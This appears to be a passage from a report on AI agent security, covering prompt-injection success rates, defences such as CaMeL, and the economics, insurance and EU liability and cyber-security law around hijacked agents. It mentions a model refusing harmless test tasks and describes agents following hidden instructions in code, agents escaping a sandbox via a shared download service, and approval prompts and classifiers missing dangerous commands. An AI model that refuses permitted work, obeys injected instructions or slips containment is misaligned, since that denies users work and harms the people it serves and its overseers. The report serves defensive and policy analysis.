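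Every model was vulnerable. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each model's share stayed roughly constant throughout the competition. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 92% chance in 500. Willison similarly calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

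The calculation probably overstates the danger of an ordinary attack. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, which a real attacker often wouldn't. Hundreds of failed attempts might also attract attention, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls for that reason. However, an attacker can practise on his own copy of a commercial agent and send the victim only an attack that has worked. Some attack strategies worked on several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so practice on one product may help against another.

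Earlier defences have often looked better in their designers' tests than they turned out to be. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences with no successful attacks in their reported results. This is a reason to be cautious about the zeros in CaMeL's results. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and listed limited testing against adaptive attacks among the main weaknesses of the evidence. CaMeL's fixed plan is a reason to expect it to hold up better than a trained habit of ignoring suspicious text, but that expectation needs to be tested.

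Even better models could take actions their owners had not authorised. A model that no attacker can manipulate might still renew a subscription because it misunderstood its instructions, as in OpenAI's invoice example. A rule outside the model that blocks new contracts would stop the renewal whatever the cause. Making a model more cautious can also lead it to complete fewer tasks. Claude Fable 5 frequently refused harmless tasks in the AgentDojo tests, perhaps because the test environment resembled an attack.

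Training and outside controls work well together, because training reduces the number of attacks that succeed and the controls limit the damage from those that do. The results for GPT-5.5 mainly affect how many more unfinished tasks an operator should be willing to accept in order to use CaMeL. A strong model with narrow permissions may be enough for an assistant that can only tidy a calendar, but if the assistant can move large sums, even a small remaining chance that an attack succeeds could justify a design that finishes fewer tasks.

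### Could a capable agent break out anyway?

Others think outside controls will fail too, because a sufficiently capable agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. They can cite the Hugging Face breach as evidence.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this escape had ordinary causes. The agents could reach the internet through the shared download service, and they could also write to the service, which let agents in supposedly separate test runs communicate. A stricter design would have limited the service to delivering approved packages. On this account, the incident is evidence that OpenAI applied the principles incompletely, but it provides little evidence about how well they would work if fully applied.

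The reply is convincing about that incident, but it doesn't show what more capable agents will do. An agent needs only one open route to get past containment, so the defender has to close them all. This is harder when containment depends on large, general-purpose services, because they have more flaws to find.

Controls outside the model have an advantage as agents improve, because engineers can inspect them and make them stricter without undoing earlier protection. If the rules already block payments to unknown accounts, adding a rule against new contracts leaves the first one in force. Retraining a model, by contrast, may fix one weakness and introduce another. Controls are also easier to build for agents that need little access. An agent that only sorts documents can run on a machine with no network connection, which leaves even a very capable model few ways to escape.

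### Should agents stay out of sensitive work?

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, a research institute that is often critical of the AI industry, attacked agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that were checking other people's code for security problems, a use both companies advertise. The agents followed instructions hidden in the code and ran the attacker's commands on the user's computer. The existing safeguards didn't stop them. This demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

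AI Now believes nobody can repair the flaw within the model, and advises organisations not to use agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It also advises against any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems, or if people will base security decisions on its output. It doesn't consider human approval a solution, because people under time pressure tend to trust the agent or tire of its requests. The competition's results support that concern, since thousands of the successful attacks left no trace in the answer a user would see.

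David C and the systems researchers agree with AI Now that the model can't be trusted to protect itself, but disagree with it about how much controls outside the model can achieve. A company could run the code-checking agent on a disposable machine with no passwords and no network connection. An attacker who took over the machine would gain almost nothing, which addresses much of what AI Now demonstrated.

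The company would still have to decide whether to believe the agent's report. Hidden instructions could make the agent declare a malicious library safe, and a sandbox wouldn't prevent that. Information flow control could label the report as untrusted, but the company asked for the report because it wanted to rely on it. For this kind of work, AI Now's objection holds even if containment is perfect. The agent can still be useful if someone can check its findings independently. The company can easily verify a reported flaw by reproducing it, so it can act on the problems the agent finds, but it shouldn't install the library just because the agent found none.

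## When does security by design pay, and for whom?

A design that stops attacks but leaves some tasks unfinished may cost its owner more than the attacks would have. A control pays for itself only if

*expected loss it removes > its price + value of the useful work it prevents*

### A break-even calculation

The invented firm's agents do work worth $2 million a year, and the firm has a 5% chance each year of a $5 million incident. Its managers are considering a control that costs $50,000 a year and would cut that chance to 1%. The firm's expected loss would fall from $250,000 to $50,000 a year, a saving of $200,000.

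If the control also prevents 5% of the agents' work, the firm loses another $100,000 and is still $50,000 better off. If it prevents 12%, the lost work is worth $240,000 and the firm is $90,000 worse off. The firm breaks even when the control prevents 7.5% of the work.

Now suppose each incident also does $5 million of harm to outsiders, such as customers whose data the agent leaks. The control saves them $200,000 a year as well, but that saving doesn't appear in the firm's accounts.

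| | 5% of work prevented | 12% of work prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's expected loss removed | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Price of the control | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Work prevented | −$100,000 | −$240,000 |
| **Result for the firm** | **$50,000** | **−$90,000** |
| Outsiders' expected loss removed | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| **Result for society** | **$250,000** | **$110,000** |

For society, the break-even point is 17.5%. If the control prevents between 7.5% and 17.5% of the work, the firm will sensibly refuse it even though society would gain. This externality problem can arise even when everyone is careful and well informed.

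The strictest designs for agents may well fall in that range. CaMeL reduced task completion by 13.4 percentage points even with the strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, which is at least 13.4% of the work. At that rate, the invented firm would lose $268,000 of work a year. It would refuse even a perfect control, since its entire expected loss is only $250,000.

The lost work may be worth less than this, because employees can often finish tasks that the agent couldn't. If they recover half of the value, the 12% case costs the firm $120,000 instead of $240,000, and the control then pays for itself.

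The yearly chance of an incident matters just as much, and few firms can estimate it well. If the true chance is 2% and the control again removes four-fifths of it, the saving is only $80,000. The firm then loses $70,000 even when the control prevents just 5% of the work.

### How much should a firm spend?

Firms can often choose how much security to buy, instead of taking or leaving a single control. In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of that choice. It starts with *v*, the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing more, and *L*, the loss from a breach. If the firm spends *z*, a breach function *S(z, v)* gives the probability that remains. The firm then chooses *z* to maximise

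*net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × L − z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the probability of a breach by less than the one before, and that no amount of money brings it to zero. The firm should keep spending until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

Suppose that every $50,000 the invented firm spends on security halves its chance of an incident. The first $50,000 lowers the expected loss from $250,000 to $125,000. The second saves another $62,500, so it is still worth spending, but the third would save only $31,250. The firm minimizes the sum of its security spending and expected loss by spending about $90,000, which leaves a 1.4% chance of an incident each year. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would cost about $282,000, more than the entire original expected loss.

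In their best-known result, Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of breach function, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the invented firm, that ceiling is about $92,000. The ceiling exists because when security is cheap, a little is enough, and when it is expensive, it reduces the loss too little to justify spending more. If halving the chance of a breach cost $10,000 instead of $50,000, the firm would need to spend only about $41,000. If it cost $200,000, the firm should spend nothing.

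A firm may also do better to spend more on a moderately vulnerable system than on a highly vulnerable one, a less intuitive result explained in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide that Gordon and Loeb co-wrote. In one of the two families, protection becomes extremely expensive when a breach is almost certain, as *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) notes. If a persistent attacker can nearly always fool a language model, money spent on making it slightly harder to fool may be wasted. The firm might do better to limit what the language model can damage. The Gordon–Loeb model can't represent that choice, because it treats *L* as fixed and least privilege works largely by making *L* smaller.

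### When the 37% ceiling fails

The ceiling depends on the shape of the breach function, and some shapes justify spending more. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed functions that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one smoothness requirement, the figure came arbitrarily close to 100%. Kjell Hausken had already found exceptions by assuming that the first money spent achieves little and later money achieves more.

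In a simple version of Willemson's extreme case, the firm can remove all of its risk for $240,000, and each dollar spent removes an equal share. Every dollar then saves about $1.04 in expected losses, so the firm should spend the full $240,000, or 96% of its expected loss. Some controls on agents look more like this than like the gradual curve, because cutting an agent off from the network ends one kind of theft altogether.

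The ceiling is also a poor test of a control that a firm must adopt whole or not at all. The control in the first example costs the firm $150,000, including the 5% of work it prevents. That is well over the $92,000 ceiling, but the firm still gains $50,000 by adopting it.

More seriously, the model's attacker never reacts to the defender. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also decides how much to invest. It finds that the best amount for a defender to spend may be as high as the entire potential loss, and that Gordon and Loeb's figures are too low for a broad range of systems. The original model may therefore suit accidents better than exploits, since an agent that deletes the wrong database isn't looking for the weakest defence.

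Attacks may also come in waves, for instance after someone publishes a working prompt injection. The original Gordon-Loeb model holds the threat constant. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes that assumption to allow for such waves.

For AI agents, the biggest omission is probably the work that a control prevents. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, observes that Gordon and Loeb gained their insight by separating information from the rest of a firm's economic activity. That separation is reasonable for papers in a locked filing cabinet, but in both cases above the firm loses more from the prevented work than it spends on the control.

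Willemson adds that nobody has reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions describes a real system. The rule of spending until the next dollar saves less than a dollar still holds, but these objections undermine the 37% figure, so a manager shouldn't use it to reject a security budget.

### Why developers may spend too little

The vendor of an agent can often provide a security control more cheaply than its customers can. Suppose 100 firms would each pay $50,000 a year to add the control themselves, while the vendor could build it into the product for $1 million a year. Building it in would save $4 million a year. But the vendor will do so only if it can charge for the control or would otherwise bear some of the losses from exploits.

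Sellers find it hard to charge for security that buyers can't see. Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, which helped to found the economics of security, takes an example from the economist George Akerlof. In a used-car market, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000.

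The buyer of an AI agent is in a similar position. A demonstration can show how quickly the agent processes invoices, but not what it would do with a hostile one. If a careful vendor charges more, a careless competitor can make the same promises at a lower price. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models what happens when clients can't observe how much firms spend on security. Firms can try to signal their spending to attract clients, but they still invest too little.

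Independent certificates would help if buyers could trust them. Anderson compares two schemes for evaluating secure products. Under the older American scheme, the Orange Book, the government evaluated products for its own use. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory and can choose whichever one asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and did not find the approach satisfactory in any of them. Anyone whom the makers of AI agents pay to certify their products will also be tempted to ask few questions.

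The rewards for being first add to the problem. A software platform becomes more valuable as more people use it, and its customers find it expensive to leave, so an early leader can hold a market for years. Anderson calls it perfectly rational in such a market to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A new platform also needs other developers to build on it, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with an administrator's privileges, so the controls were often irrelevant. Many AI agents now run with all of their user's permissions for much the same reason.

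The best recent example is Clawdbot, the open-source agent later renamed OpenClaw. According to Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, it gained more than 85,000 stars on GitHub in one week in early 2026. Researchers had meanwhile found that it stored credentials in plain text, left gateways exposed and had excessive permissions. Unit 42, which belongs to the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, expects companies to accept more risk because agents are efficient.

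Clawdbot fits Anderson's argument but doesn't prove it. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it than buying it, and some of the people who starred Clawdbot may have known about the flaws and decided that the agent was worth the risk. Because Clawdbot is free, its popularity also can't show that buyers refuse to pay for security. A better test would be to offer companies two agents that differ only in their verified security and record how much more they pay for the safer one.

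Some customers do insist on security. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers who hated approving their coding agent's every step. Their company wouldn't let them skip the approvals because doing so was too dangerous, so one of them began building a safer alternative himself. A vendor could sell such customers a product that is both safe and convenient.

### Who bears the loss?

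Even a buyer who can judge security perfectly has little reason to pay for protecting strangers. Attackers can flood a website with traffic from thousands of hijacked home computers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's point that the owner of a computer might happily spend $100 on software to protect it, but is unlikely to spend even $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon. Anderson and Moore compare this to air pollution. The White House Council of Economic Advisers makes the same point about companies in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warning that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment".

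Bank fraud provides some evidence that security depends on who pays when it fails. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent it more effectively. The countries differed in other ways too, so liability may not explain the whole gap. But the comparison suggests that we can judge a firm's security better by whether the firm loses money when it fails than by how much the firm spends on it.

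AI developers bear part of the cost of their failures, as OpenAI did when it delayed training runs after the Hugging Face breach. Outsiders bear the rest, and including their losses in the Gordon–Loeb model raises the ceiling on sensible security spending. If each incident costs the invented firm $5 million and outsiders another $5 million, the ceiling doubles from $92,000 to about $184,000. Nobody has measured the difference between these two ceilings for a real AI developer.

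### Security that costs more than it saves

Externalities can also point the other way, when the people who demand security don't pay for it. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. Experts count the harm that their advice might prevent and treat the user's time as free. Herley proposes that advice is worth following only if

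*cost of following it < Δp × H*

where *Δp* is the reduction in the user's chance of becoming a victim and *H* is the harm to a victim.

He applies this to phishing, in which a fake website collects people's passwords. By his own earlier estimate, Americans lost $60 million a year to it, or 33 cents for each of 180 million people online. At the minimum wage of the time, 33 cents was about 2.6 minutes' pay. So even perfectly effective advice on spotting fake web addresses did more harm than good if it took more than 2.6 minutes a year to follow. Banks usually refunded the victims, so users didn't bear most of this loss.

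Herley thinks experts make a mistake by describing the worst case. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing in a year, so the harm to a victim was about 270 times the average harm per user. Even an accurate warning about what happens to victims may therefore be a bad guide to how much effort every user should make.

Some of Herley's inputs are open to question. Nobody has good data on how often weak passwords lead to theft, as he says, and the $60 million leaves out the hours victims spend repairing the damage. He also accepts that most security advice has some benefit. But he argues that the benefit has to be larger than the cost, and that few of the people giving advice had checked whether it was.

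### Approval prompts

An agent that asks permission before each action also takes up its user's time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the approved commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

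In a test by Anthropic, human reviewers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the software blog Hyrax. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By contrast, confirmation by a simulated user prevented all harm in the Texas A&M tests.

Suppose the invented firm relies on such prompts. Its 50 employees each answer 40 a day, spending ten seconds on each, for 220 working days a year. At $100 an hour, their time costs about $122,000 a year, although the prompts appear to cost nothing. If the employees caught every dangerous action, the firm would save its full expected loss of $250,000 and the prompts would be a good investment. If they catch 13.6%, the firm saves only $34,000, a net loss of $88,000 a year.

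Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier instead of the user to judge commands. In the same test, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be partly because the keenest users adopted it first. Anthropic also sells the product and ran the test itself. The classifier might block a smaller share of dangerous commands from attackers who had studied it, so the 89% result doesn't justify giving an agent dangerous permissions it doesn't need.

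People seem to consider questions carefully when those questions are rare and important. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Many of the rejected plans were presumably unhelpful rather than dangerous, but users had to read them to reject them. A firm might therefore get more protection from one question about a large payment than from forty about routine commands.

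Herley's argument is weaker against controls that need no attention from users, such as withholding a password from the agent. But these controls still add work or expense. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), rigid defences can also increase the amount of text a model has to process, which customers usually pay for by the token.

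### The cost of waiting

Building security in before release can also delay a useful product. Suppose the control would take the invented firm a month to install. If the firm waits, it loses a month of its agents' work, worth about $167,000. If it starts at once without the control, its expected loss for that month is about $21,000. Starting at once therefore leaves the firm $146,000 better off, and the net benefit is still $125,000 after counting the harm to outsiders.

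This calculation supports releasing first only if the firm can add the control a month later at a similar price. If adding it to a running system costs $200,000 more, the firm should have waited. The case for delaying release is strongest for architecture, because it is the hardest thing to change later. The calculation also assumes that the firm will add the control later, even though the agents will by then be earning money and the managers may have seen a month without trouble.

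### Which losses are worth tolerating?

Payment companies accept a steady amount of fraud because stopping all of it would drive away honest customers. Herley quotes PayPal's head of security as putting total fraud at 0.41%. If that means 41 cents for every $100 customers pay, a new security check that halved fraud would save about 20 cents per $100. A company that earned $3 on each $100 would lose money on the check if it deterred more than about 7% of honest payments.

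The same reasoning applies to an agent that sorts receipts and occasionally misfiles one. Someone can correct the mistake in a minute, and having a person review every receipt would remove most of the reason for using the agent. Any harm also falls on the firm itself, so it has good reason to notice if mistakes become more common.

Payment fraud is easier to tolerate than many agent failures because it consists of many small losses. A payment company can measure its fraud rate every week and tighten its checks when the rate rises. The invented firm has a 5% chance of an incident each year, so it would wait 20 years on average for one. It could run its agents for a decade without learning whether the true chance was 2% or 10%.

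Expected loss is also the same for a 5% chance of losing $5 million as for a certain bill of $250,000. A large bank might consider the two equally bad, but a firm with $3 million in reserves could survive the bill and would go bankrupt if it lost the $5 million. Such a firm should pay more for protection than the break-even rule suggests, or stop giving its agents access that could cost it $5 million.

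## What do law, liability and insurance change?

If a $5 million loss would bankrupt a firm, it can buy insurance, which replaces a small chance of ruin with a yearly premium. But if the firm doesn't have to pay for the harm it does to other people, insurance gives it little reason to protect them. Governments can create a reason by making companies liable for their victims' losses. They can also require security measures before a product goes on sale, or publish voluntary guidance.

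For AI agents, the EU has relied mainly on binding rules, and Britain and the United States mainly on advice:

| Instrument | Problem it addresses | Who must act | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Buyers can't see how secure a product is | Makers, importers and distributors of digital products | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The same, for AI in sensitive uses | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
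| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Harm to outsiders from the most capable models | Providers of those models | August 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers don't bear consumers' losses | Makers and importers of products, including software | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Operators may not know which controls to use | Nobody (voluntary) | 1 May 2026 |
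| UK code of practice on AI cyber security | Developers lack a common standard | Nobody (voluntary) | January 2025 |

### When do insurance premiums reward good design?

An insurer can learn things about rare losses that a single firm can't. With 1,000 clients like the invented firm, it would pay for about 50 incidents a year, enough to compare clients that use a control with those that don't.

Suppose the insurer charges each client its expected loss and adds nothing for its own costs. The control from the earlier example would then cut the firm's premium from $250,000 to $50,000. The firm would save as much as it would without insurance, so it would have the same reason to adopt the control.

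But if the insurer can't tell which clients have the control, it will charge them all the same. The firm then has no financial reason to spend $50,000 on it, which economists call moral hazard. A 10% discount would save the firm only $25,000. If the firm also had to bear the first $1 million of any loss, the control would save it $40,000 in expected losses and $20,000 in premium. That would cover the control's price and leave $10,000 to offset any work lost by using it.

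Insurers need data on costs and safeguards to set such discounts, but public accounts of incidents rarely include it. An inspection can also be out of date within a day, because the operator can widen the agent's permissions.

Shared components are a bigger problem for insurers. If 100 such firms depend on one component that fails for everyone at once, their insurer collects $25 million a year and faces a $500 million bill about once in 20 years. If the failure comes after four years, the premiums collected by then will cover only a fifth of the bill. An insurer therefore has good reason to cap or exclude such losses.

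Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional wording from January 2026 that lets them exclude generative AI losses from general liability cover. By contrast, in 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. Neither development shows that firms with safer agents pay lower premiums.

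An insurance exclusion leaves the loss with the firm, which restores the firm's incentive to prevent such losses. But a firm with $3 million can't fully compensate victims who have lost $5 million, so the victims would bear the rest.

### A claim against the maker of a hijacked agent

Liability law determines whether victims can claim compensation. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a maker must pay for certain kinds of harm from a defective product even if the maker was not careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The rules cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*.

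Suppose Maria uses an AI assistant at home to manage her email and files. A stranger sends her a message with hidden instructions. The assistant deletes a folder of family photos, emails her tax return to the stranger and pays him €2,000 from her account.

Maria can bring a claim because she is a private individual. She can claim from the assistant's maker and, if another company supplied a defective model, from that company too. If the maker is outside the EU, she can claim from its importer or authorised representative. The maker can't use its terms of service to limit its liability to her, because the directive overrides such contract terms.

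A claimant has to prove that the AI assistant was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public may reasonably expect. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and any security requirements that affect safety.

It is hard to predict how courts will apply this to prompt injection. The maker could argue that nobody can expect an assistant to resist every hidden instruction when no model can. Maria could reply that she only needed an assistant that kept deleted files for a month and couldn't pay strangers without her approval, which doesn't require a perfect model. Her argument is probably stronger, because the maker could have chosen that design.

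A warning in the manual would not make a defective assistant safe. The maker might be liable even if the assistant had asked for approval and Maria had clicked "yes" without reading, because the directive's introductory text says makers should foresee lapses of concentration. Constant approval prompts may therefore give the makers that rely on them less legal protection than they expect.

Much of the evidence would be on the maker's servers. Once Maria has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose that evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses, or if Maria proves an obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.

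If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, Maria only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The maker may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Its most obvious defences look weak:

- *A criminal caused the damage.* An attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the maker's liability.
- *Nobody could have known.* This defence works only if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not enough to discover the defect. Prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022, and the defence does not cover known defects that are merely hard to fix.
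- *The defect appeared after the sale.* The maker can't use this argument if the defect came from software it controls, or from its failure to supply a necessary security update.

A court could still reduce the payment if Maria had been negligent, for example by ignoring a security update that would have stopped the attack.

### The losses that the directive leaves out

Maria could claim the cost of restoring her photos, but not if she had a free backup. She probably couldn't recover the €2,000 under the directive, because it does not cover pure economic loss, meaning money lost without an injury or damage to property or data. It also does not cover privacy violations, such as the theft of her tax return. She might have claims under data protection, contract or payment law, but the new rules on proof would not apply to them.

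Businesses can't claim under the directive, so Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) concludes that software sold only to businesses is largely outside its scope. The directive covers damage to a laptop used both at home and for work, but not the loss of data used for both. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes such data as covered, which contradicts the directive's own explanation.

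These limits exclude most of the incidents whose costs are known. The owners in the earlier table lost money, credentials or work data, so the directive would have given them little or nothing even if it had been in force. The couple whose assistant deleted a folder of photos come closest to being covered.

The start date may limit the new rules less for agents than for other products. An assistant on sale before 9 December 2026 comes under the old 1985 rules. But a product that is substantially modified, including by a software update, counts as new. If a maker replaces an assistant's model in 2027 and gives it new powers, a court might apply the new rules from that date.

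Each EU country also has to pass its own law. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, while 13 countries had reported no significant progress. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that the government had not yet published a draft law.

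### Would liability change a maker's decision?

In the earlier example, a control that prevented 12% of the agents' work left the firm $90,000 a year worse off but saved outsiders $200,000. If the firm had to pay for at least 45% of outsiders' losses, it would at least break even by adopting the control. But if the law covered only a third of those losses and half of the victims claimed successfully, the control would save the firm only about $33,000 in compensation, and the firm would still refuse it.

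The law firm Covington (2025) expects claims to become more common, partly because the directive covers software and more kinds of damage. An insurer that has compensated a victim can take over the claim, which could matter for small losses. Few people would sue over €300 of data recovery, but an insurer might pursue 10,000 such claims together.

The new regime has no results yet, so the earlier comparison of bank fraud between countries is still the better evidence for liability. The European Commission must evaluate the directive's costs and benefits around the end of 2030, six years after it entered into force. EU countries must publish their final appeal judgments, so researchers will be able to see how courts treat hijacked agents.

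The Biden administration proposed a similar change in its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy. The proposed law would have stopped powerful software makers from disclaiming all liability by contract, and it would have included a "safe harbour" to protect companies that followed secure development practices. Congress has not passed such a law, so American victims still depend on their contracts and on older state and federal law.

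The safe harbour would have given careful makers more certainty than the EU directive does, but its value would have depended on what its standard covered. A standard that covered only how quickly a company fixed bugs could have protected a maker that patched promptly but gave its agents far too much access.

Britain may move closer to the EU on product liability. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the UK's strict liability law. It plans to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

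### Security requirements before sale

Liability mostly applies after someone has been harmed. The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) instead sets conditions for selling digital products in the EU. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces the main conditions. Makers must design products to be as secure as the risks require, and must sell them with secure default settings and "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A business customer can agree to different default settings.

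A strict reading of that last requirement could keep any AI agent that reads outside text off the market, because prompt injection is a known weakness without a complete fix. Regulators will more likely read it less strictly, since the Act ties the requirement to the product's risk assessment and applies it only "where applicable". They could ask whether the maker limited what a hijacked agent can do, which would favor makers that give agents narrow permissions and make deletions recoverable. Nobody will know how regulators read the rule until the duty applies in December 2027.

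The Act is meant to help buyers who can't judge security for themselves. A maker puts the CE mark on its product to declare that it meets EU rules. According to Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance*, however, makers can check their own products unless the Act classes them as "important" or "critical". The "important" products include operating systems, browsers and password managers. An agent in neither category could go on sale without outside inspection.

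Anderson complained that vendors seeking security certificates could pick a lenient laboratory. Vendors that assess themselves face even less scrutiny, though the Act at least lets regulators punish those whose products fall short.

Whether the Act covers an agent may depend on how its maker delivers it. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act generally excludes standalone cloud services but covers a product's own remote processing. The Act probably covers a coding agent that developers install on their laptops, along with the maker's servers that run its model. The same agent might fall outside the Act if customers could only reach it through a website, although the liability directive makes no such distinction.

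Researchers could use this boundary to test the Act. If serious flaws became rarer in installed agents than in comparable cloud agents after December 2027, that would be evidence that the Act works. They would have to check that makers had not moved their riskiest agents to the cloud.

### Twenty-four hours to report

The Act's reporting duties already apply. Until September 2026, companies shared information about flaws mainly by choice (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). Makers must now send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report later.

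Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* explains that the reporting deadline starts running once a quick initial assessment establishes with sufficient certainty that someone is exploiting the product, even if the maker doesn't yet know the full details. The maker must also warn affected users, but can withhold technical details that would help other attackers.

These reports could reveal exploits that companies would otherwise keep quiet, but they won't fill every gap in the public record. They go to the authorities, and the European Commission says that the national team receiving a report may, in exceptional cases, delay sharing it with other countries' teams. Accidents may also fall outside the reporting duty. A flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if a malicious actor has used it, so an agent's mistaken deletion would be reportable only if it qualified as a severe incident.

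The duty to notify probably wouldn't have made OpenAI tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion any sooner. It requires makers to notify EU authorities and the users of their products, but not outsiders whose systems an agent enters.

Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €25 million. Mondaq describes these fines as if they already applied to late reports. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, points out that some parts of the Act took effect early but the article on penalties did not, so the fines may apply only from December 2027. ComplexDiscovery's reading fits the text better. If it is right, makers must report for 15 months before the Act's fines can be used to enforce that duty.

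### The AI Act's narrower duties

Article 15 of the AI Act deals more directly with attacks on AI. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. This requirement would apply to the recruitment system that a candidate could manipulate through his CV, because the Act treats AI used to select job applicants as high-risk. An ordinary email assistant usually isn't high-risk, even if it has access to its owner's private files.

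These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Companies can use the extra time to prepare, but some will meanwhile sell systems whose architecture is expensive to change later.

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the computers they run on, for example against theft. This does little for a customer whose agent has too many permissions, since the company that built the agent around the model usually chose those permissions.

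### Advice without penalties

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* is the best-known official guidance on AI agents. CISA (2026) released it on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls the 30-page document the first cybersecurity guidance on agents from these five countries.

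According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the agencies advise organisations to build in security controls from the outset and begin with low-risk tasks. Starting with such tasks helps firms find common mistakes while the risk is low, but it is less useful for finding rare ones. A firm with a 5% yearly chance of a serious incident has about a 97% chance of completing a six-month trial without one.

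CAISI's request for evidence is likely to lead to more advice. NIST said the replies would inform voluntary guidelines and CAISI's own research. CAISI also asked what stops companies from using existing security guidelines, which is useful to know before writing new ones.

The British government published its voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security in January 2025. One of the code's 13 principles is to design AI systems for security as well as for functionality and performance. The European standards body ETSI later turned the code into a standard, which buyers can require in contracts. A developer that ignored the standard could lose a sale or face a claim for breach, even though the code itself carries no penalty.

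Advice works best for a firm that wants to protect itself but doesn't know how. It won't persuade a well-informed firm to lose $90,000 for the benefit of strangers. It could still influence courts, since a judge deciding how much safety the public may expect from an agent might look at what official guidance recommended when its maker designed it.

### Compliance costs, open source and outdated rules

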